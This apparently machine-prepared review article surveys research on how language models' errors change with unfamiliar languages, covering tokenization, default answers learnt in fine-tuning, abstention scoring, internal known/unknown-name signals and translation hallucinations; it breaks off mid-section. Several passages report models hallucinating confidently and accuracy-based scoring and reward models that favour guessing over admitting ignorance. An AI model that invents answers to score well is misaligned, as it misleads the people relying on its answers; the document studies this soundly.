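# How the errors of language models change when the language is unfamiliar: hallucination, inconsistency and reliance on surface cues

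## What counts as unfamiliar language, and what an error profile is

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it. It gets its abilities from the text its developers train it on, which includes a great deal of standard English, much less Bangla, and almost nothing in regional languages that people mostly speak and seldom write. Unfamiliar language is input whose language, dialect, vocabulary or phrasing is rare or absent in the training text, and the rarer these are, the more unfamiliar the input is.

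Models tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar language, and researchers usually report this as a fall in accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Accuracy does not distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. A wrong answer may be invented, may change when someone repeats the question, or may depend on a single word in the question that should have made no difference. An error profile describes the kinds of errors a model makes, as distinct from how many it makes. Two models with equal accuracy can have very different profiles, and a fall in accuracy does not show whether the profile has changed too.

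### From training text to an answer

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a model into three stages. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next at each point in a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. The model gains most of its grammar and factual knowledge at this stage. The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In this case, each example pairs an instruction with a good response, because a model that has only been pre-trained may continue a question instead of answering it. In the last stage, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers train the first model to produce responses that the second one scores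 highly.

The unit of prediction is the token, a chunk of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which the journal paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, from 2026, writes as

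p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = ∏ p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁).

Each factor depends on all the tokens sampled before it. If the first token of a date of birth is "March", the model will most likely go on to complete a date in March, even if the evidence for March was weak.

Temperature is a setting that makes these draws more or less even. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 84% and 16%, and 2 changes them to about 60% and 40%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. How much a model's answers vary between runs therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, and an experimenter who asks each question once at temperature zero will see no variation.

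### Rare words in pieces

A separate component, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from very small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear next to each other in a body of text, until the vocabulary reaches its set size. As a result, frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces.

Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, measured this on the tokenizers of recent models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. The Claude and Gemini tokenizers averaged well over 0.75 words per token on the 5,000 most frequent English words. For random dictionary words, the average was between 0.35 and 0.45, or two to three tokens per word. Damaged spelling has a similar effect. When Roberts et al. replaced more and more characters of an essay at random, the number of characters per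 token fell exponentially.

The gap in token counts is wider between languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Bangla, Hindi and Urdu need three to five times as many tokens as English, and *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) found that Piedmontese, a regional language of north-western Italy, takes more tokens than English, Italian or French when its speakers write it in non-standard spelling.

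Token counts measure unfamiliarity only roughly. Roberts and colleagues translated essays into many languages and found no significant correlation between a language's characters per token and its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The writing system also matters, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the amount of text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the languages with the least training text are the most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer, with the caveat that scarcity and writing system go together in its set of 31 languages. The paper also gives evidence that the way text is split into tokens does some harm itself. A tokenizer built from all 31 languages improved the prediction of test sentences in 30 of them compared with one built from six languages with plentiful text, while prediction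 in English hardly changed. This result concerns text prediction and does not show which wrong answers a badly split question leads to.

### Unfamiliar form and unfamiliar knowledge

A question can be unusual in several ways. It may be in a language that is rare in the training text, or in a well-covered language but with dialect, slang or misspellings. It may use the vocabulary of a narrow subject, or use common words in odd phrasing. Kumar and Mishra's survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) has separate entries for most of these, including unfamiliar knowledge, style and language, reworded prompts, and noisy spelling. They add that the categories overlap.

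Changing the language, spelling or phrasing of a question does not change the right answer. For example, the capital of France is Paris whether the question is in English or Piedmontese. This kind of change is called covariate shift. In the notation of *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), where x is the input and y is the answer, p(x) differs between training and test but p(y | x) does not. Input changed in this way is one kind of out-of-distribution input, meaning input that differs systematically from the training data.

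A fact the model never learnt is a different problem from unfamiliar language, and it can come up even in plain English. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. That date is rare in the training text or missing from it.

Unfamiliar language and unfamiliar facts usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Specialist vocabulary usually comes with specialist facts, and people who write in a small language often ask about places and people that only that language's speakers write about. Roberts and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the latitude and longitude of 48,000 towns and cities. The more tokens a name needed for its length, the further off the answer tended to be. Splitting a name awkwardly may make the town harder to locate, or obscure towns may have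 both rare names and little written about them. Roberts and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but the correlation doesn't show which is right.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 models by researchers at Google and the Technion, offers a better way to separate form from knowledge. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each in two ways. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. To find out whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in two phrasings and in two directions (for example, which band first played at a certain club, and at which club the band first played). They collected eight answers to each question at a temperature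 of 1. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right, and a fact counted as recalled only if the model passed all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning that such models can write out before they answer. The best models had stored only a few percentage points fewer rare facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

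The 95–98% should not be taken as a figure for knowledge in general, because a fact counts as recalled only if the model succeeds on all four phrasings, which is a strict standard, and because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as a source. The questions also varied in phrasing and direction but not in language. Still, the result suggests that when a strong model gets an unusual question wrong, it may well contain the fact, and the form of the question may be preventing recall.

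### Three kinds of error that overlap

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the given text does not support. Huang and colleagues treat these as two separate types. A response that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone is the first type, because it conflicts with real-world facts. A summary that places the origin of the Nile in mountain ranges, when the passage being summarised places it in the Great Lakes region, is the second, because it conflicts with the source. A garbled greeting full of misspellings is an error but not a hallucination, because it is neither fluent nor plausible.

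To identify a hallucination, a judge needs one answer and something to check it against. Inconsistency is a property of a set of answers. It is measured by response variance, which is how much a model's answers to the same question differ between runs. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong. The literature uses "inconsistency" loosely. Huang and colleagues apply it to contradictions inside a single answer, such as a solution that goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3, and Kumar and Mishra also count different answers to reworded versions of a question. Rewording changes the input, so different answers may come from the wording or from random sampling. Only repeating the identical question isolates the effect of sampling.

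Reliance on surface cues causes both errors and correct answers. A surface cue is a word, an overlap of words or a sentence pattern that accompanied an answer in training but wasn't the reason for it. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the two share most of their words, the answer in the training examples is often yes, so a model that responds to the overlap will score well. It will also answer yes when asked whether "The clerk greeted the senator" follows from "The clerk was greeted by the senator", although it doesn't. Inspecting an answer can't reveal that the model relied on the cue, even if the answer is repeated a hundred times. The experimenter has to change the input so that the cue and the meaning suggest different answers, and researchers have built test sets, such as HANS, for that purpose.

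A single wrong answer can involve all three kinds of error, so their shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose someone asks a model ten times who designed a little-known iron bridge, and it answers "Gustave Eiffel" six times and gives other names four times. Eiffel had nothing to do with the bridge, so his name is a hallucination. The answers differ, so the model is inconsistent. If Eiffel disappears from the answers when the questioner drops the word "iron" but keeps the bridge's name, that word was a surface cue. The overlap between hallucination and inconsistency is called confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as a form of hallucination in which the model lacks the knowledge and its answers are arbitrary or contradict each other from run to run. A model can also hallucinate consistently, giving the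 same false answer every time.

### The same accuracy with different errors

The same accuracy can result from different patterns of error. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of 100 questions correctly in standard English and 70% in a dialect. In the dialect, it might have a 0.7 probability of answering each question correctly in each run, or it might always answer the same 70 questions correctly and always give the same wrong answer to each of the other 30.

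| Out of 100 questions, on average | Each right with probability 0.7 | 70 always right, 30 always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in any one run | 30 | 30 |
| Right in one of two runs, wrong in the other | 42 | 0 |
| Wrong in both of two runs | 9 | 30 |
| Wrong in all of five runs | 0.2 | 30 |

The two cases look the same in a single run. In the first, a user who asks several times and takes the most frequent answer will nearly always get the right one. Asking again doesn't help in the second, because the 30 errors are fixed mistakes, wrong answers that are also the model's most frequent answers. Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two.

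Lower accuracy by itself makes answers more variable, which can mislead a comparison with standard English. Suppose the errors in standard English were also scattered, with each question having a 0.9 probability of being answered correctly. Two runs would then disagree on about 18 questions in 100, compared with 42 in the dialect. The answers are much less stable in the dialect, but only the probability of a correct answer has changed, and the number of disagreements per error has fallen from 1.8 to 1.4. To show that the error profile has changed, an experiment has to compare inputs of similar accuracy or look only at the errors.

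Differences this large also occur between real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports results for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. But o4-mini gave false answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained (declined to answer) on most of the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, and the paper argues that such scoring rewards guessing.

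### Errors with other causes

A model may fail on an unusual question for reasons other than its unusual form. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and later input, as one of several causes of error. Their example is the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, which may be unlikely in the training text and may cause errors in certain models. They also list problems too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time, falsehoods in the training text that the model reproduces, models poorly suited to the task, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, their theory predicts that a model fresh from pre-training will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, however ordinary the wording.

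The causes of an error are easy to confuse. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The input could be unfamiliar, since few people write such questions. The model also receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spells the word out and answers 1. Assuming that both models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model unsuited to the task may be a greater factor than unfamiliar input.

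If a model gets a village mayor's birthday wrong when asked in Piedmontese, the error proves little about the effect of the language unless the same model does better when asked several times in English or Italian.

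## Default answers when a question is not recognised

A model produces an answer even when a question matches nothing it has learnt, because the software keeps drawing tokens until the response is complete. The answer may be an invented name, an arbitrary choice among the options given, or "I don't know". In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that fine-tuning determines which of these the model gives. They hypothesised that a model learns a single default response from the fine-tuning examples it can't connect with anything from pre-training, and falls back on that response when a later question is equally unfamiliar.

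### One guess for every unfamiliar question

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the answers in the examples. If an example asks for the capital of France, pre-training has already linked the question to the answer, and fine-tuning only needs to bring out that link. But if an example gives "Ghent" as the birthplace of a painter whom the pre-training text never mentioned, nothing in the model connects her name to Ghent. The model can still lower its loss by learning that the answers to such questions are names of towns, and which towns come up most often.

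Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf(y) = arg min over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over all examples (xᵢ, sᵢ) in D_unf.

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, each made up of a question xᵢ and its answer or scoring rule sᵢ. A possible response is written y, and L is the loss. P_unf is the single probability distribution over responses that gives the lowest total loss when the model uses it for every unfamiliar example. The question xᵢ does not appear in the loss, so the guess is the same for every question.

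When each example has a target answer, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. A model that has to guess without using the question then minimises its average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency. Suppose the unfamiliar examples are multiple-choice questions, and the target is B in half of them and C in the rest. Giving B and C 50% each results in an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D results in ln 4, about 1.39, and giving B 100% results in an infinite loss on the questions whose target is C.

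The formula describes an extreme case, in which the model can't tell unfamiliar questions apart. In practice the painter's name might sound Flemish, which would make Ghent a better guess than Osaka. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar and that these need a more detailed account.

### Changing the labels on unfamiliar examples

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model that is small and old by 2026 standards. Within each comparison, the training differed only in the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. They judged familiarity by how well the model did before fine-tuning. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, an example counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, a question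 counted as unfamiliar if the model got it wrong in more than six of 12 attempts.

For MMLU, the researchers trained one copy on examples whose target answers were spread evenly over the four letters. They trained another copy on familiar examples with the same even spread and unfamiliar examples whose target was B half the time and C the other half. Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the evenly trained copy's predictions drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the other copy's predictions drifted towards half B and half C. The researchers plotted the test questions separately by correct letter, so a difference in which letters were correct can't explain the drift.

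These two defaults would produce different patterns of error at the same accuracy. If the correct letters are evenly spread, both copies score 25% on questions they don't recognise at all. The evenly trained copy has a one-in-four chance of being right on every question. The copy with the B/C default is right half the time when the answer is B or C, but it is never right when the answer is A or D, even if the question is repeated many times.

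In the TriviaQA experiment, researchers trained one copy of the model on the true answer to every training question, whether or not the model could have known it. For another copy, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". Both copies gave mostly correct answers to familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers, while the second said "I don't know" more often.

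To test whether the second of those results arose only because the model had seen "I don't know" in training, the researchers trained a control copy on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but without tying them to unfamiliar questions. This copy's responses did not vary with the familiarity of the test question, so the number of abstentions in the training data does not by itself teach a model when to abstain. The abstentions have to be attached to questions that the model can't answer, and these differ from one model to another.

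The same problem affects the reward model, which scores the first model's responses during training. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. These models came to rate unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and as incorrect if all were incorrect. A reward model that rates unfamiliar answers too highly can then train the first model to make things up.

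They tested the consequences for longer texts by having Llama 2 7B write short biographies and plot summaries. After ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the facts in the biographies and 45% of those in the plots were true. Further training with a standard reward model, which had learnt from GPT-3.5's responses, raised these shares to 53% and 54%. They also built a "conservative" reward model from Llama 2 7B's own responses, so that the unfamiliar examples were mostly false and earned low scores. Training with this one instead raised the shares to 64% and 80%. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the ordinary fine-tuned model described a small, yellow, furry dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

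### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The model has no target answer to copy, so its default becomes the response with the highest average reward across the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. They trained once with a reward of −3 for abstaining and once with 0.

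Blind guessing among the four options of an MMLU question is worth

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75.

A random guess scores between −3 and 0 on average, so a model that recognises nothing in the question should guess if abstaining loses 3 points and abstain if it loses nothing. As questions became less familiar, the trained copies made more random guesses under the first rule and abstained more under the second. Before this stage, the researchers had trained the MMLU copies to pick a fifth option, E for abstaining, half the time, so both responses were available from the start.

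A model that recognises part of the question may have a better than one-in-four chance of being right. If that chance is p, the expected score for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when p is above 60%. If abstaining scores −3, answering is better whenever p is above zero. This holds even on TriviaQA, where there are no options to choose from and a blind guess has an expected score barely above −3.

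Scoring by accuracy also favours guessing, because an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer. It is equivalent to giving +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong answer or an abstention (add 3, then divide by 5, to get 1 and 0). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its scoring guide suggests that an abstention can earn less than a fair response containing hallucinations.

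One proposal is to state the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L).

| Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Blind guess among four | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rule that penalises abstaining | +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 | 0% |
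| Reward rule that doesn't | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 | 60% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| One point off for an error | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Three points off for an error | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 75% |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version, illustrates the conflict with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer was kept, and otherwise the model abstained. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who compares versions by accuracy would reject the procedure.

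Kang and colleagues changed the reward and watched a small model's behaviour change. Kalai and colleagues show that a developer who maximises accuracy would want the model to guess, and that public tests encourage this. They don't measure how much any company's training rewards guessing, and GPT-5-mini's many abstentions on SimpleQA show that a developer can train against the incentive. However, fine-tuning for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining, according to a finding from AbstentionBench, a test built from many kinds of unanswerable questions. The finding is cited in *PhantomBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to concepts that don't exist. It would fit the incentive argument if the training rewarded only correct final answers.

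### Internal signals for known and unknown names

If a model gives a default answer only to unfamiliar questions, something inside it must distinguish them from familiar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals that separate familiar from unfamiliar names in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They first sorted the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether Gemma could state facts about them. A name counted as known if Gemma got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

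They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature was active on an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

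The researchers next tested whether changing these signals changed the answers. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's influence from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them slightly, and in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the internal numbers they were added to. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

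Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have attached the refusal to a signal that already existed. This would explain why the placement of the "I don't know" labels mattered so much in the TriviaQA experiment, since fine-tuning would have a signal to attach abstention to only if the labels were tied to unfamiliar questions. However, nobody checked for these features in Kang and colleagues' models, so the link between the two studies is a conjecture. *PhantomBench* found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones, which is a further reason to think that models treat obscure names and non-existent ones alike.

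In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan". The model has plenty of facts about the basketball player, but one extra letter is enough to make the name register as unknown. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests how an unusual spelling could trigger the default response to a question that the model could otherwise answer.

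The model could also make the opposite error and answer when it should abstain. If a question in Piedmontese contains a famous name in its usual spelling, the known-name signal may be active even though the model has misunderstood the rest of the question. Ferrando and colleagues used only English examples, so they didn't test this.

### From unfamiliar facts to unfamiliar languages

Kang and colleagues deliberately kept the form of their questions constant. The test questions came from the same sets as the fine-tuning questions, and only the knowledge that they required became less familiar. The researchers expect plausible falsehoods when a question goes beyond what the model learnt in pre-training, and nonsense when it doesn't resemble the fine-tuning examples. A question in a rare language may meet both conditions, so the experiments don't directly predict how a model will answer it.

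A model can know a fact in one language and still be unable to use it in an unfamiliar one. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by continuing a model's pre-training on text with no Persian mentions of certain people and things, so the model could have learnt facts about them only from English. Its transfer score, which measures how many of those facts it could use in Persian, was 39.9%, and the paper concludes that most of them remained inaccessible. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls facts that a model holds but can state only under some phrasings "prompt-sensitive known knowledge". If the default response depends on whether the model can access a fact, then asking about such a fact in Persian should trigger that response, even though asking the same question in English would not.

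Whether a model invents an answer or abstains by default would then depend on whether abstention learnt in English carries over to other languages. A direct test would repeat the TriviaQA experiment with English "I don't know" labels and ask the test questions in other languages. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models of up to seven billion parameters to abstain on questions about dates and periods, but it used only English and leaves other languages as an open problem.

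Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, studied models' internal signals rather than their trained behaviour. They wrote pairs of questions such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?", where the second has a false premise, and translated them into seven other languages. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to tell the two kinds of question apart. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, a probe trained on English questions was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer in the layer where probes carried over best between languages, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Most of the signal is therefore common to both languages, and the researchers recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy with a fixed linear adjustment to the internal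 numbers.

The gap between languages is much larger in the models' answers. Xiao and colleagues scored the chat versions of two Qwen models on only the false-premise questions, with and without a hint that the premise might be false.

| Score on false-premise questions (%) | English | Vietnamese | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.6 | 19.7 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with hint | 41.5 | 44.2 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
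| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.5 | 61.9 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B with hint | 72.1 | 68.0 | 44.9 | 38.1 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models may fail to use information they contain. The Vietnamese results for the smaller model fit this conclusion well, since a hint more than doubled its score. The hint hardly helped that model in Khmer and Lao, which it may not understand or write well enough. All the questions in this test had false premises, so the hint was always correct, and the scores don't show how often it would make a model reject a valid question.

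External methods for deciding whether a model should answer also work less well in low-resource languages. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) found that the performance of existing methods, developed and evaluated in English, fell by 8.4% on average in these languages. Its own method has the model comment on a proposed answer in several related languages before deciding whether to abstain. This improved the accuracy of the decisions by up to 9.2% in low-resource languages.

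In ordinary use, models seldom decline a question because of its language. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) compared models on several multilingual tasks, one of them covering 141 languages, and found that they produced incorrect output far more often than they explicitly refused. Asking the models which languages they support was no safeguard, because their answers changed with the wording of the question.

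*HealMed* (2026) counted refusals in 3,600 answers per model to open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash never. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. If the answers were spread evenly over the languages, 2% is eight refusals out of 400. The count covers all outright refusals that contain no useful information, including those made for safety reasons, so these refusals may not be admissions of ignorance. A low refusal rate is not a fault if the answers are correct, which these counts do not measure.

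Deciding when to answer "I don't know" may be harder for a model with partial knowledge of a language than for one with none. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that has no knowledge of Māori and can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in it, while a model with some knowledge of Māori has to work out how confident it is. They report no experiment testing this.

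*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek, measuring how often they failed to abstain and how often they abstained unnecessarily. Under a standard prompt, most models rarely abstained, and only two versions of Qwen3 did so on about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. A prompt that warned of unsolvable problems raised abstention sharply in every model. Gemma 4 31B and the Qwen3 models then identified unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

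Once the prompt invited abstention, these models abstained too readily in French and Greek, contrary to the simple prediction that less familiar languages lead to more guessing. The result may not extend to questions about obscure facts in a rare language such as Piedmontese, because an unsolvable problem is different from a missing fact and French is not a rare language. With the warning, two models that had received extra training in a particular language caught many more of the unsolvable problems in that language, but also rejected many more of the solvable ones. The extra training seems to have made them readier to abstain in that language without making them much better at telling which problems had a solution.

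## Fluent translations that ignore the source text

A translation model doesn't need outside facts about the world, because the source text contains everything that belongs in the translation. If the output describes something else, the model has failed to use its input. Neural translation models are prone to this error when the text is unfamiliar, and the resulting sentences are often fluent.

### A language model with an extra input

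The neural translators of the late 2010s had an encoder, which turned the source text into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one token at a time using those numbers and the tokens it had already written. The decoder is therefore a language model of the output language that takes the source text as an extra input. When the source text is unlike anything in training, the encoder's numbers may be of little use, but the decoder can still rely on the words it has already written. It can continue a sentence that starts "In patients with renal" without using the source text, and no step checks that the translation covers all of that text.

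Older statistical systems split the source text into short phrases, looked up possible translations of each phrase in a table built from existing translations, and used a separate language model to help choose and order them. A translation was complete only when it covered every phrase. On unfamiliar text, these systems tended to produce a jumble of badly chosen fragments that still came from the source text.

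### Equal scores, different errors

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two kinds of system on German-to-English translation. They trained both on 1.1 million sentence pairs of medical text, then tested them on medical text and four other kinds: laws, IT text such as computer manuals, the Koran, and film subtitles.

They scored the output with BLEU, which compares it with a human translation. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the human translation. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares, lowers the score if the output is shorter than the human translation, and reports the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

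| Test text | Words absent from medical training text | Statistical system (BLEU) | Neural system (BLEU) | Neural system trained on all five kinds (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.4% | 58.4 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 9.4% | 19.8 | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| IT | 20.1% | 21.4 | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Koran | 18.6% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 15.9 |
| Subtitles | 18.2% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Average without medical | – | 11.8 | 11.7 | 35.4 |

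Outside medicine, the two systems had almost the same average score, 11.8 and 11.7. To see whether they also made the same errors, the lead author judged 100 sentences of each kind, mixed with human translations as a check, without knowing which system had produced them. The author rated fluency from the English alone, then used the German to rate adequacy, or how well the translation conveyed the content. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

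By this definition, 35% of the neural system's translations outside medicine were hallucinations, compared with 4% of the statistical system's. On medical text the figures were 2% and 1%. The method also classed 2% of the human translations as hallucinations, so it flags a few even among good translations. In one example, the German for "But be subtle about it" became "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", a sentence that would be normal in a medicine's information leaflet.

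Although the two systems had equal BLEU scores, the neural system conveyed the meaning less often. The judge rated 84% of its translations outside medicine as inadequate, compared with 57% of the statistical system's. About 42% of the neural system's inadequate translations (35 in 84) were at least partly fluent, compared with 7% of the statistical system's (4 in 57). A reader who speaks no German would therefore notice most of the statistical system's failures but miss many of the neural system's.

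In another example, the translation departs from the source text halfway through. The German clause said that production in Turkey was 1.3% of Chinese production, but the neural system translated this as 1.3% of "a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug manufacturers use these cells to make many medicines, so "hamster" is likely to follow "Chinese" in medical text.

Müller and colleagues considered two simpler explanations for the low scores. The first, that the new texts contained too many unknown words, doesn't fit the results for IT text, which had the highest share of unknown words but on which both systems did far better than on the Koran or subtitles. The second is that the new texts were harder to translate whatever the training data. When the researchers trained the neural system on all five kinds of text, its average score outside medicine rose from 11.7 to 35.4, and it did slightly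 better on law than on medicine. They conclude that the new texts weren't inherently harder. This is convincing for law and fairly convincing for IT, but scores on the Koran and subtitles stayed below 20. Those texts may be hard to translate, or the human translators may have worked more freely, which lowers BLEU even for a good translation.

The researchers reduced hallucinations most with reconstruction, which trains the model to recover the source text from its own translation. This is difficult if the translation has left things out. A single judge found that reconstruction lowered the hallucination rate outside medicine from 35% to 29%, or by about 24 sentences in a sample of 400. Retraining the model on its own translations raised BLEU more (to 13.1, compared with 12.5 for reconstruction) but lowered the hallucination rate only to 33%. BLEU is therefore a poor guide to whether a method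 has reduced hallucinations.

Müller and colleagues also compared the systems on translation from German into Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers. After training on 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly legal text, the neural system scored 18.9 on blog posts and the statistical system scored 15.5. Nobody judged these translations by hand, so the study has no hallucination rate for a low-resource language.

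### How a wrong opening takes over

During training, the decoder predicts each word of a human translation from the source text and the translation's preceding words. In use, the preceding words are the decoder's own output and may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A model trained only on correct preceding words has not been trained to recover from errors, and may rely too heavily on what it has already written.

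Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this contributes to hallucination, using the same medical training text and the same test texts. They gave two versions of a neural system further training with a method that avoids the mismatch, minimum risk training. The model writes several complete translations ỹ of a sentence (four in this case), and training minimises the expected loss

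R = Σ p(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y),

where x is the source text and Δ(ỹ, y) measures how far each translation is from the human translation y. The model therefore learns from text that it wrote itself.

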